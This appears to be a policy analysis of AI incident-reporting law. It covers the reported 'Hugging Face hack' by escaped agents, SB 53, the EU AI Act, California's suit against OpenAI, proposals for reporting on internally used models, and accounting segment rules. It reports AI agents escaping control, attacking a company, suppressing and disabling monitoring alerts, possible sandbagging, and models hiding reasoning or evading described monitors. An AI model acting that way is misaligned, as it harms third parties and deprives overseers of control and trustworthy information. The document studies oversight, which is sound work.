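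Hundreds of agents escaped together and attacked an outside company, so the state's case would seem weak if it replied that the episode did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion was reasonable given what the public knew when he spoke on 10 August, but it looks doubtful now that METR has published its findings, which came out in late August.

A later episode fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI would struggle to invoke the evaluation exclusion for agents doing ordinary work. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,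 who chairs the Assembly committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right that the developer would have had to report it, because that bill's definition of a safety incident included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition did not require an injury.

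### Proposals to widen the definition

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so, and that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta had not triggered the law either. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

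This would be an improvement, because it would cover the period in which the Hugging Face attack happened. But in its published wording, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor, and a company can monitor its models without telling the state what it sees. The proposed definition also covers only attacks on third parties, so it would exclude an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring and did nothing else.

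On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The legislature would still have to change the statute.

A wider definition would bring in many more reports for staff to read. Ziosi treats how to sort incident information as a design choice California still has to make, but also urges the state to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. An aviation-style system that collected every near miss would need far more staff than one that covered only deaths. But the state could reduce the work by requiring only brief notices for harmless escapes and full reports for all other incidents.

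### Why the attack's status under EU law is disputed

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An informal briefing differs from a formal incident report, though, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act's duties extend.

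Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, and that lawyers contest the Act's reach. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the investigation as the first enforcement test for the EU's rules.

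The dispute is possible because the Act defines a serious incident by four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models fits this definition only if a lawyer can present it as serious harm to property or a breach of data protection law. That argument is easier to make under the Code of Practice, which names cybersecurity breaches and which OpenAI signed. But a company could argue that a code of practice cannot widen the Act's definition.

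The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so it also matters which model was responsible. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the attack.

OpenAI seems to have formally reported one incident but not another. Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about this but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact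 with the company. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack, relying on two older bodies of law. His first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other parties' systems without permission. His second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

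Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests. IBTimes UK stresses that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office says the full scale is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The office also says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

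OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. That makes sense if the state still thinks the attack was not reportable, but SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the laws Bonta chose, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those two remedies could cost the company far more than the $2,500 penalties.

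The case shows that a state can act against a developer after an incident that its reporting law does not cover. But a lawsuit is a slow way to obtain information. The public learned of the attack from OpenAI's announcement in July, but learned the figure of 80 only in November, from the Attorney General's complaint.

### The securities rule on cyber incidents

Since 2023, American securities law has also required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those important to a reasonable investor. Companies report them under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important events that cannot wait for the next regular report. A company must file within four business days of determining that the incident is material.

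The company therefore makes the decision that starts its own deadline. If it discovered a break-in on 1 March and judged it material on 1 April, it would file in early April. To limit delays, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, requires the company to make its judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Lawyers can argue about what is unreasonable, but a company can't avoid filing by postponing its judgement indefinitely.

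Item 1.05 would have done little to require disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was privately held and did not file reports with the SEC. Even for a listed developer, the item covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If its agents attacked a third party, that party's losses would not by themselves require a filing. The company might have to file if the agents had also compromised its own network, as California alleges happened at OpenAI, and if investors would consider the incident important.

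### Who decides, and from when

| Rule | What the company has to conclude | When the period starts | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | The event fits one of the four definitions | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The event fits the Act's definition | When the developer knows of the incident | 72 hours |
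| EU Code of Practice | Its model was involved in a serious incident | When the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The incident is material to investors | When the company reaches that conclusion | Four business days |

Under all of these rules, the company first decides whether an incident must be reported. An authority can disagree later, but only if it learns of the incident in some other way.

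California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery and, unlike the deadline in Item 1.05, doesn't depend on a separate finding. This makes California's rule stricter for deaths, which anyone can recognise, but makes little difference for deception. Deception counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so a company could say that it was still investigating and had not yet discovered anything reportable. SB 53 has no equivalent of the SEC's ban on unreasonable delay.

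The Hugging Face case shows how a reporting deadline can depend on what "discover" means. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If SB 53 had covered the episode and noticing that activity counted as discovery, the 15 days would have run out by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If discovery meant establishing that the agents had attacked another company, OpenAI would have had until some time after the attack. A report in June could have warned others. After the attack, a report would have given the state little information beyond what OpenAI was about to announce.

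SB 53 also doesn't say whose knowledge counts as the company's. An engineer might see a falsified log on Monday, mistake it for a software bug and file a routine ticket that the safety team doesn't read until a month later. A court might well decide that the company knew on Monday, but the company will probably count the 15 days from when the safety team understood the incident. If nobody has the job of reading such tickets, the 15 days may never start. A developer's internal organisation can therefore affect even a duty that depends on outside facts.

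New York's original 2025 text dealt with part of this problem. Its 72-hour reporting period could start as soon as a developer learned facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so a company could not gain time by postponing its conclusion. This rule is better than California's, though it still depends on someone in the company learning the facts.

### What companies tell investors about AI incidents

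Lawmakers could also use the materiality test directly by leaving incident reporting to securities law. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much the public learns about AI harms this way. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 securities filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the risks mentioned in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and disinformation.

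For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. This fits the materiality test, because a crash involving driver-assistance software leads to lawsuits and recalls that cost shareholders money, while no single person can easily sue over damage to public debate.

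Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In the other "disclosed" cases, the filing mentioned a type of risk, possibly just in a general warning that AI can make mistakes. For 845 incidents, the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and revised it without adding anything about that risk in another 44%.

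A generic warning may not even show that a company is exposed to a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research in which companies' warnings at first correlated with later breaches. The correlation weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

Companies seem to be disclosing more. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The overall share also depends on how risks are categorised. It was 42% with seven broad risk types instead of 24, and 26% if a mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure.

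The study has several limits, which its authors mostly acknowledge:

- The databases depend on media coverage, so they miss incidents that nobody reported and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies.
- Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents.
- The sample leaves out private companies. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic is missing too.
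- Two AI models did most of the sorting, although they agreed closely with a human on the samples that the researchers checked.
- The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident was financially trivial or whether the company kept quiet about a real loss. They do not claim that the companies broke the law.

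These incidents are also far milder than those SB 53 is meant for. An event that killed 50 people would surely be material to almost any company. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a materiality test would have led a very large listed company to disclose an incident like the Hugging Face attack, since the direct losses might be a tiny share of its revenue.

Some researchers have proposed that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K. Allmendinger and colleagues think this could narrow the gap but that securities disclosure alone cannot close it. The SEC has so far declined to adopt AI-specific rules and relies on materiality instead. An AI item with the same test as Item 1.05 would probably produce few reports, for the reasons the study found. Listing the events to report, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into another company's systems, would work better.

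The form already has a precedent in Item 1.04, which requires a mining company to file within four business days of receiving certain safety orders from the federal mine regulator, such as an order to withdraw workers from imminent danger. The company must file whether or not it thinks investors would care, and the four days start with the order rather than with the company's own conclusion. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. An AI item could not copy this yet, because no American regulator inspects AI developers and issues orders of that kind. It would also not cover any developer that stays private.

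## What must be reported about models used only inside the company?

Besides incident reports, California requires large developers to submit regular confidential reports on the risks of models their own staff use. New York will also require these regular reports from January 2027. Neither state says much about what they should contain.

### Why internal use matters

An AI company's most capable model is often not yet available outside the company. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026). The gap may have shortened since then. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

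Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. At the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It said it did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

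Models used inside a company often have access that customers' models lack, for example to the systems that train new models, the code for safety tests and the model weights. Some of them do AI research. If such a model had goals its developer did not intend, it could tamper with its successor's training data or sabotage a safety test, and the damage might carry over into later models. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. That is the company's own figure, but developers will probably give a model that useful a lot of access.

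Employees could also misuse internal models. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, mainly for testing, that lack the usual safety training and filters. An employee planning a cyberattack with one of these would have a better tool than any customer. Delaney and colleagues also expect that companies may hold back models that greatly speed up research, to avoid helping competitors. This would widen the gap between internal and public models.

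### What the law requires

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model used only inside the company. The state relies instead on a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which a large frontier developer must send to the Office of Emergency Services. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

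The statute lists four things that the state's incident report form must cover, but it includes no such list for internal-use summaries. Cal OES's filing page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't add one. It links to a secure portal and quotes the statute. A developer could fairly argue that it had complied by sending in a single page stating that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk acceptable.

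The bill originally would have made these assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their removal from public disclosure among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The legislature did not ask for more detail in return.

Three months is also a long time between summaries. If Anthropic had filed summaries on 1 February and 1 May, the one covering Mythos Preview would have come more than three weeks after the public announcement, and the state would have learned of the model from the news. The statute mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but it is unclear whether this means updates to the summary or to the schedule.

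New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services could fill it by making rules, which would probably be the quickest fix in either state.

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Ziosi and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to take account of the models they are "using", as well as those they are developing or selling, when they write their safety frameworks. Under Measure 7.1, they must also tell the AI Office "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is better than California's rule in one respect, because the company must describe the use even if it has not assessed the risk.

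However, signatories prepare this description as part of the report on a model they are putting on the EU market, so a model that stays inside the company might never have such a report. The AI Office gets some advance notice from the safety framework, in which signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. It might learn that a company expects to cross a cyber threshold within a year, but not when the company actually crosses it.

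### Two proposals for the content

In a proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues call for each report to make a "safety case", meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the internal use is acceptably safe. It should cover both the danger of a model doing harm on its own initiative and the danger of an employee or contractor misusing, stealing or altering a model. For each danger, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity.

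For a model that might sabotage research, the evidence could look like this:

- **Means:** how well the model writes software, and whether it can act without its monitors noticing
- **Motive:** what it does in "honeypot" tests, where it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved
- **Opportunity:** how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch

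For an employee, evidence on means would include how much the internal model adds to what public models offer. Evidence on motive would include background checks and past security violations, and evidence on opportunity would include how many people have each kind of access.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm to weaken first, because models keep improving. They think motive will matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes behave well in tests while pursuing other goals. For now, a regulator should probably give most weight to opportunity, because a developer can test it directly by attacking its own controls.

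The developer would only have to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. This is a sensible way to focus the report, but the standard gets looser as public models become more dangerous. An internal model that fails the test one year could pass it the next with no change to the model or its safeguards.

To deal with very short reports, the proposal would also require a developer to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it left out any of the listed kinds of evidence. Without that explanation, a regulator can't tell whether a test was irrelevant or the company simply never ran it.

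Charnock and colleagues, who work at MATS Research in Berkeley, propose a list of 15 questions instead. The questions fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities**, such as how internal models score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use
- **Usage**, such as which tasks the models do, and whether they run for seconds, hours or days without human direction
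- **Safety mitigations**, such as which safeguards are in place, and whether anyone has tried to break them
- **Governance**, such as which uses the company prohibits, and who has access

Answers to a list like this are easier to compare across companies than long arguments, but a company could answer every question without explaining why its models are safe. The two proposals would work well together, with the answers used as evidence for the safety case.

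Two proposals differ on which models to cover. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released. Charnock and colleagues would include any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. Suppose a company releases a model and then has it write the training code for the next one. The first proposal might not require a report on this, because the model is no more capable than the public version, but the second would. SB 53 refers to the internal use of a developer's frontier models, released or not, so the broader scope fits the law better. Delaney and colleagues accept that California developers should file at least a brief report on models outside the scope of their proposal.

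Both proposals keep the three-month report as a minimum and add reports when something important changes. Delaney and colleagues would allow 14 days for an update after a change undermines the previous safety case. If that period had started with the first internal use of Mythos Preview, a regulator would have had a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. But the developer decides whether its own safety case still holds, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. They add that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports.

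Regular reports would also cover events that SB 53's definition of an incident may miss. Delaney and colleagues want developers to include any worrying behaviour by a model, however minor, such as trying to do something it had no permission to do. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report that its internal agents suppressed monitoring alerts, without first deciding whether this was a "critical safety incident".

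### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Charnock and colleagues pick one question from each of the four categories for companies to answer first, because they think these questions offer a large benefit with little burden. The table lists who could use the answers and the suggested recipients.

| Question | What a regulator would learn | What a competitor or attacker might learn | Suggested audience |
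| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities: how do internal models differ from public ones? | Whether a jump in, say, hacking ability has already happened | That a stronger model exists, and what it is good at | The regulator at once, and the public after a short delay |
| Usage: what share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | How easily a model's errors or sabotage could reach the next model | How far the company has automated its research, and where checks are thin | The public for the overall share, and the regulator for the breakdown and any defects found |
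| Safety mitigations: which safeguards apply? | Whether anything would stop a misbehaving model | Which monitors to evade, and how | The public for a general description, and the regulator or a trusted evaluator for the details and test results |
| Governance: which behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond? | Whether the company has a plan, including when it would withdraw a model | Which behaviours nobody is watching for | The public for a summary, and the regulator for the full plan |

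Some of the remaining questions are more sensitive. The share of computing power that goes to internal models would help a government see how fast AI research is being automated, but a rival that saw the figure rise might speed up its own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rounded or normalised figure, or giving it only to regulators.

Delaney and colleagues would put almost everything about employees into a separate confidential annex. A document that explains how a company vets its staff and monitors their access would be useful to a spy. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. An AI model that found a description of its monitors could also use it to avoid them.

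These are good reasons for secrecy, but embarrassment is a weaker one. Charnock and colleagues list damage to reputation as a drawback of disclosure, yet public pressure might push a company with poor safeguards to improve. The best reply, which they take from METR, is that companies may avoid looking too closely if they have to publish what they find. A regulator that keeps reports confidential may therefore learn about more problems than the public would through mandatory publication.

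Reporting helps only if the regulator can understand the reports and check them. Delaney and colleagues warn that reports are of little use if regulators lack the capacity to assess them. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because their published safety frameworks create a written record. This seems optimistic, since the record is useful only to someone who can compare it with what happens inside the company.

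### Results before and after safeguards

Neither state law specifies which version of a model a developer should test. If a model doesn't help someone make a chemical weapon, it may lack the ability, or its safeguards may be preventing it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should therefore report results for the model both without and with its safeguards.

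If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, a thief who stole it would gain little. If it has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the company has to protect the weights and stop users from tricking the model into answering. Testing only the version without safeguards would not show whether the safeguards work. A model without dangerous knowledge might agree to every dangerous request, and nobody would notice that its safeguards were useless until a more capable successor had the same ones.

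Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with models from 2024. They estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry, then gave it 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on the chemistry questions, with 70% to 75% correct, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. The test is only a rough illustration because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they relied on multiple-choice questions that the released models rarely refused.

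For models used inside the company, a regulator needs test results without safeguards, because some employees can use the helpful-only version and refusals by the public version are no evidence about what those employees could do. One objection to requiring results both with and without safeguards is that a safety case needs only one good argument. If a model can't help with a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it would. Bowen and colleagues reply that both results help a company prepare for its next model, but for internal use, employees' access to the helpful-only version is a stronger reply.

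Another objection is that a company might have to create an unrestricted model just for the tests, and someone could steal it. Companies that already keep helpful-only versions would take on little extra risk, but would still need to restrict access to them.

The second draft of the EU's Code asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. Under the final Code, evaluators may get a version with minimal safeguards, which makes the comparison possible. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies publish at least whether a model crossed a given danger threshold, and send the exact results to a government institute.

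Their proposal mainly addresses people misusing a model. It is less informative about models that misbehave by themselves, because such a model might deliberately do badly in the tests. For such models, Delaney and colleagues recommend "control evaluations", in which testers give a model a harmful goal and see whether it can get past the company's monitoring.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

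Anthropic and OpenAI both published information about internal use in early 2026. Delaney et al. and Charnock et al. cite much of it, but it answers some of their questions much better than others.

Anthropic disclosed the most about capabilities. Its system card for Mythos Preview gave the date internal use began. Although the company did not plan a general release, it published detailed test results and described the model's leap in hacking ability. It also tested a helpful-only version in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology. The content of these disclosures largely meets the proposals, but the public got the information six weeks after internal use began. Whether California's emergency office was told earlier is confidential.

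On usage, Anthropic said that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. OpenAI said its research team used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. These statements confirm that models help build other models, but they don't show how closely people check the work. Charnock and colleagues cite no company that has published the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. That figure would probably be the most useful of the four, since it measures oversight directly and takes little effort to report.

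Both companies said more about safeguards. OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents and which teams handle alerts. Anthropic reported a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, which checked, among other things, whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests. It also trained models to be misaligned to see whether its monitoring would catch them. David Rein of METR then spent three weeks attacking part of that monitoring and found several new weaknesses, so the company's description on its own would have made the monitoring look better than it was.

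Some of Anthropic's disclosures were unflattering. The company reported that it had accidentally trained Mythos Preview on the model's own written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking from monitors, and that it did not know how much this had affected the final model. In its February 2026 risk report, it admitted that its security could not yet stop sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues still find that the largest gap is in reporting on insiders, but their proposal would send most of that information to regulators rather than the public.

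In May 2026 METR published the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Such access goes further than either proposal, which would mostly leave regulators to rely on what developers write. SB 53 does not require developers to give outside evaluators this access, so they could refuse next time.

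## How does segment reporting follow a company's internal organisation?

Under American and international accounting standards, a listed company reports on its parts to investors according to how its management divides and reviews them. Accountants call this the "management approach". The figures investors receive therefore depend partly on how the company runs itself, as California's summaries of internal-use risks do.

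### Why investors want figures for a company's parts

A segment is a part of a company, such as a product line or a region, whose results the company reports separately. Company totals can hide large differences between the parts. If one division earns $50 million and another loses $40 million, the company reports a profit of $10 million, the same as if each had earned $5 million. Investors would want to be able to tell these cases apart, because closing the loss-making division could greatly increase the company's profit.

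The magazine CFO reports that in January 2000, when Motorola's shares cost $139, the analyst Albert Meyer thought the market was valuing each of its businesses as if it were the best in its industry. He compared the profit margins of Motorola's segments with those of leaders such as Intel, which he could not have done from the company's totals. He found the margins poor and issued warnings before the shares plunged. Technology shares in general fell that year, so the plunge doesn't prove that his reasoning was right.

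In 1976, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, issued SFAS 14, a standard on segments. It required companies to report by industry and by geographic area, as FASB's *Background information and basis for conclusions* explains. An "industry segment" was a part of a company that sold a product, or a group of related products, mainly to outside customers and for profit, according to the definition quoted in the SEC's *Segment Reporting*. A company had to report the revenue, operating profit and assets of any industry segment that made up at least 10% of the total on one of those measures.

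Companies had room to decide which products were "related". One that made hospital scanners and home test kits could treat them as two industries, or call both medical equipment and report one. FASB studied almost 7,000 public companies, and about 75% of them said they operated in only one industry between 1985 and 1991, according to CFO. Many companies do have only one business, so this figure doesn't show how many were hiding separate ones. But analysts complained that the standard let too many companies count as a single segment.

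### From internal reports to published segments

In June 1997 FASB replaced SFAS 14 with SFAS 131, which became ASC 280 when FASB codified its rules in 2009. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards many other countries use, adopted almost the same text as IFRS 8 in 2006. Both standards apply only to companies whose shares or debt trade publicly, or that are preparing for this, so an AI developer that stays private does not have to report segments under either.

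A company starts by identifying its chief operating decision maker, the person or group that allocates resources to the company's parts and judges their performance. Whoever performs this function is the chief operating decision maker, whatever their job title. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments* says this is often the chief executive but may be a group of executive directors. Bunce (1999) points out in *It's Time to Implement Segment Disclosures* that a company can have only one chief operating decision maker.

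The company then looks for its "operating segments". A unit is an operating segment if it meets three conditions:

- it does business from which it may earn revenue and incur expenses, including business with other parts of the company
- the chief operating decision maker regularly reviews its results in order to allocate resources to it and judge its performance
- separate financial information about it exists

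A new unit can qualify as a segment before it has earned any revenue, but a headquarters that earns no revenue does not qualify. For the same reason, an AI developer's safety team would not normally be a segment.

Some companies have one set of managers for products and another for regions, and the decision maker reviews both sets of results. According to *IFRS 8 Operating Segments* (2006), the IASB originally proposed that these companies should report by product, but respondents objected that this contradicted the management approach. Under IFRS 8, the company therefore chooses whichever breakdown best helps investors understand the business. In practice, most segments are lines of business. *Hidden Figures*, by Cheng and Wang, cites research on American companies in 2017 that classed 65% of segments as lines of business, 19% as geographic and 16% as a mixture.

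The company may next choose to combine operating segments if they have similar economic characteristics, which should give them similar long-term profit margins. The segments must also be similar in their products, production processes, customers, methods of distribution and, where relevant, regulation. The standards don't define "similar".

Two size tests then determine which segments the company must report separately. It must report any segment that accounts for at least 10% of one of the following:

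- the combined revenue of all operating segments, including sales between them
- the combined profits of the profitable segments or the combined losses of the others, whichever is greater
- the combined assets of all operating segments

The reported segments must also bring in at least 75% of the company's revenue from outside customers. If they don't, the company has to add smaller ones until they do. Without this test, a company with 20 equal units, each with 5% of the total, might report none of them. The test would require it to report 15, unless it could combine some. IFRS 8 suggests that a report with more than ten segments may be too detailed, so the company could argue for reporting fewer. Everything left over goes into an "all other" category.

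For each reported segment, the company discloses a measure of profit or loss, and usually of assets. These are the figures the decision maker uses, and they need not follow normal accounting rules. The company must also disclose certain other items, such as depreciation and interest expense, if the profit measure includes them or the decision maker regularly receives them. In 2024 the committee that interprets the international standards confirmed that an item included in the profit measure must be disclosed even if the decision maker never sees it separately. A company therefore can't avoid disclosing depreciation merely by giving its chief executive a single profit figure with depreciation already deducted.

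Finally, the company reconciles the segment totals with its overall accounts by listing the differences between them, such as head-office costs that it did not charge to any segment.

### A company with four units

A hypothetical medical equipment company has four units, which make scanners, laboratory instruments, supplies and home tests. The four managers report to the chief executive, who reviews each unit's results every month. No unit sells to another.

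The home tests unit has revenue of $60 million out of the company's $1,000 million, and assets of $50 million out of $800 million, so it fails two of the 10% tests. But it loses $30 million a year, and the threshold for the profit test is $14.5 million, which is 10% of the $145 million the other three units together earn. The company therefore has to report home tests separately.

The company would struggle to combine home tests with laboratory instruments at this stage, because their profit margins are hard to call similar. Laboratory instruments earns 15% on its sales, while home tests loses 50% on its sales.

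Then the company puts the head of home tests under the head of laboratory instruments. The chief executive now receives a single set of results for both. The table shows the segment report before and after the move, in millions of dollars.

| | Revenue before | Profit before | Revenue after | Profit after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanners | 500 | 80 | 500 | 80 |
| Laboratory instruments | 300 | 45 | 360 | 15 |
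| Supplies | 140 | 20 | 140 | 20 |
| Home tests | 60 | −30 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Total for segments | 1,000 | 115 | 1,000 | 115 |
| Head-office costs | | −25 | | −25 |
| Company profit before tax | | 90 | | 90 |

Every total is unchanged and every figure is correct, but the $30 million loss no longer appears, and laboratory instruments looks like a mediocre business with a margin of about 4%. Investors could also miss later changes. If home tests lost $60 million the next year while laboratory instruments earned $75 million, the combined segment would again show a profit of $15 million.

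The similarity test doesn't prevent this, because it restricts when a company may combine operating segments, and home tests stopped being an operating segment when the chief executive stopped reviewing its results. A company can therefore reorganise so that two units are reported together, even if the test would have barred it from combining them as separate segments.

A company cannot remove an operating segment just by redrawing its organisation chart. If the chief executive still received monthly results for home tests and used them to set its budget, there would be a strong case that home tests was still an operating segment. The company's best reply would be that an operating segment generally has a manager who answers directly to the decision maker. Under IFRS 8, when the decision maker uses more than one set of figures, whether each unit has a responsible manager and what information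 goes to the board can determine which set defines the operating segments.

The company may have had good reasons for the move. Perhaps the two units share a factory that one manager can run better than two. Investors lose the same information either way. Bunce warned companies in 1999 that auditors and the SEC might view changes to the decision maker's reports "with considerable skepticism". The SEC's staff still often question how companies identify their segments, according to EY's *Segment reporting* (2026).

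### What the company must report however it organises itself

Some disclosures cover the whole company and don't depend on its segments. Deloitte's *Segment Reporting* explains that they are meant to keep some comparability between companies that organise themselves differently. They cover three subjects:

- **Products and services:** revenue from outside customers for each product or service, or for each group of similar ones, unless this is impracticable
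- **Countries:** revenue from the company's home country, from all foreign countries together and from any single foreign country that is material, with a similar breakdown of long-lived assets such as factories
- **Major customers:** the amount of revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of the total, and which segments earn it

In the example, the company should still disclose the $60 million in revenue from home tests, because test kits for consumers are a different product from laboratory instruments. It might argue that both are diagnostic products and belong in one group. Even if it reported them separately, investors wouldn't see the loss, because the company-wide rules require only revenue by product, not profit.

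SFAS 14 also required companies to report profit by geographic area, but SFAS 131 requires this only if a company's segments are geographic. The fixed disclosures show where a company's revenue comes from but little about where it makes a profit or loss.

The SEC kept some requirements that went further than SFAS 131 when it adapted its own rules to the standard. A company had to name a customer that provided at least 10% of its revenue if losing that customer would seriously harm the business, whereas the standard requires only the amount. The SEC also wanted a clear minimum for reporting revenue from classes of similar products, so it kept a numerical threshold, generally 10% of total revenue, which home tests, at 6%, would not have reached.

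### Earlier years after a reorganisation

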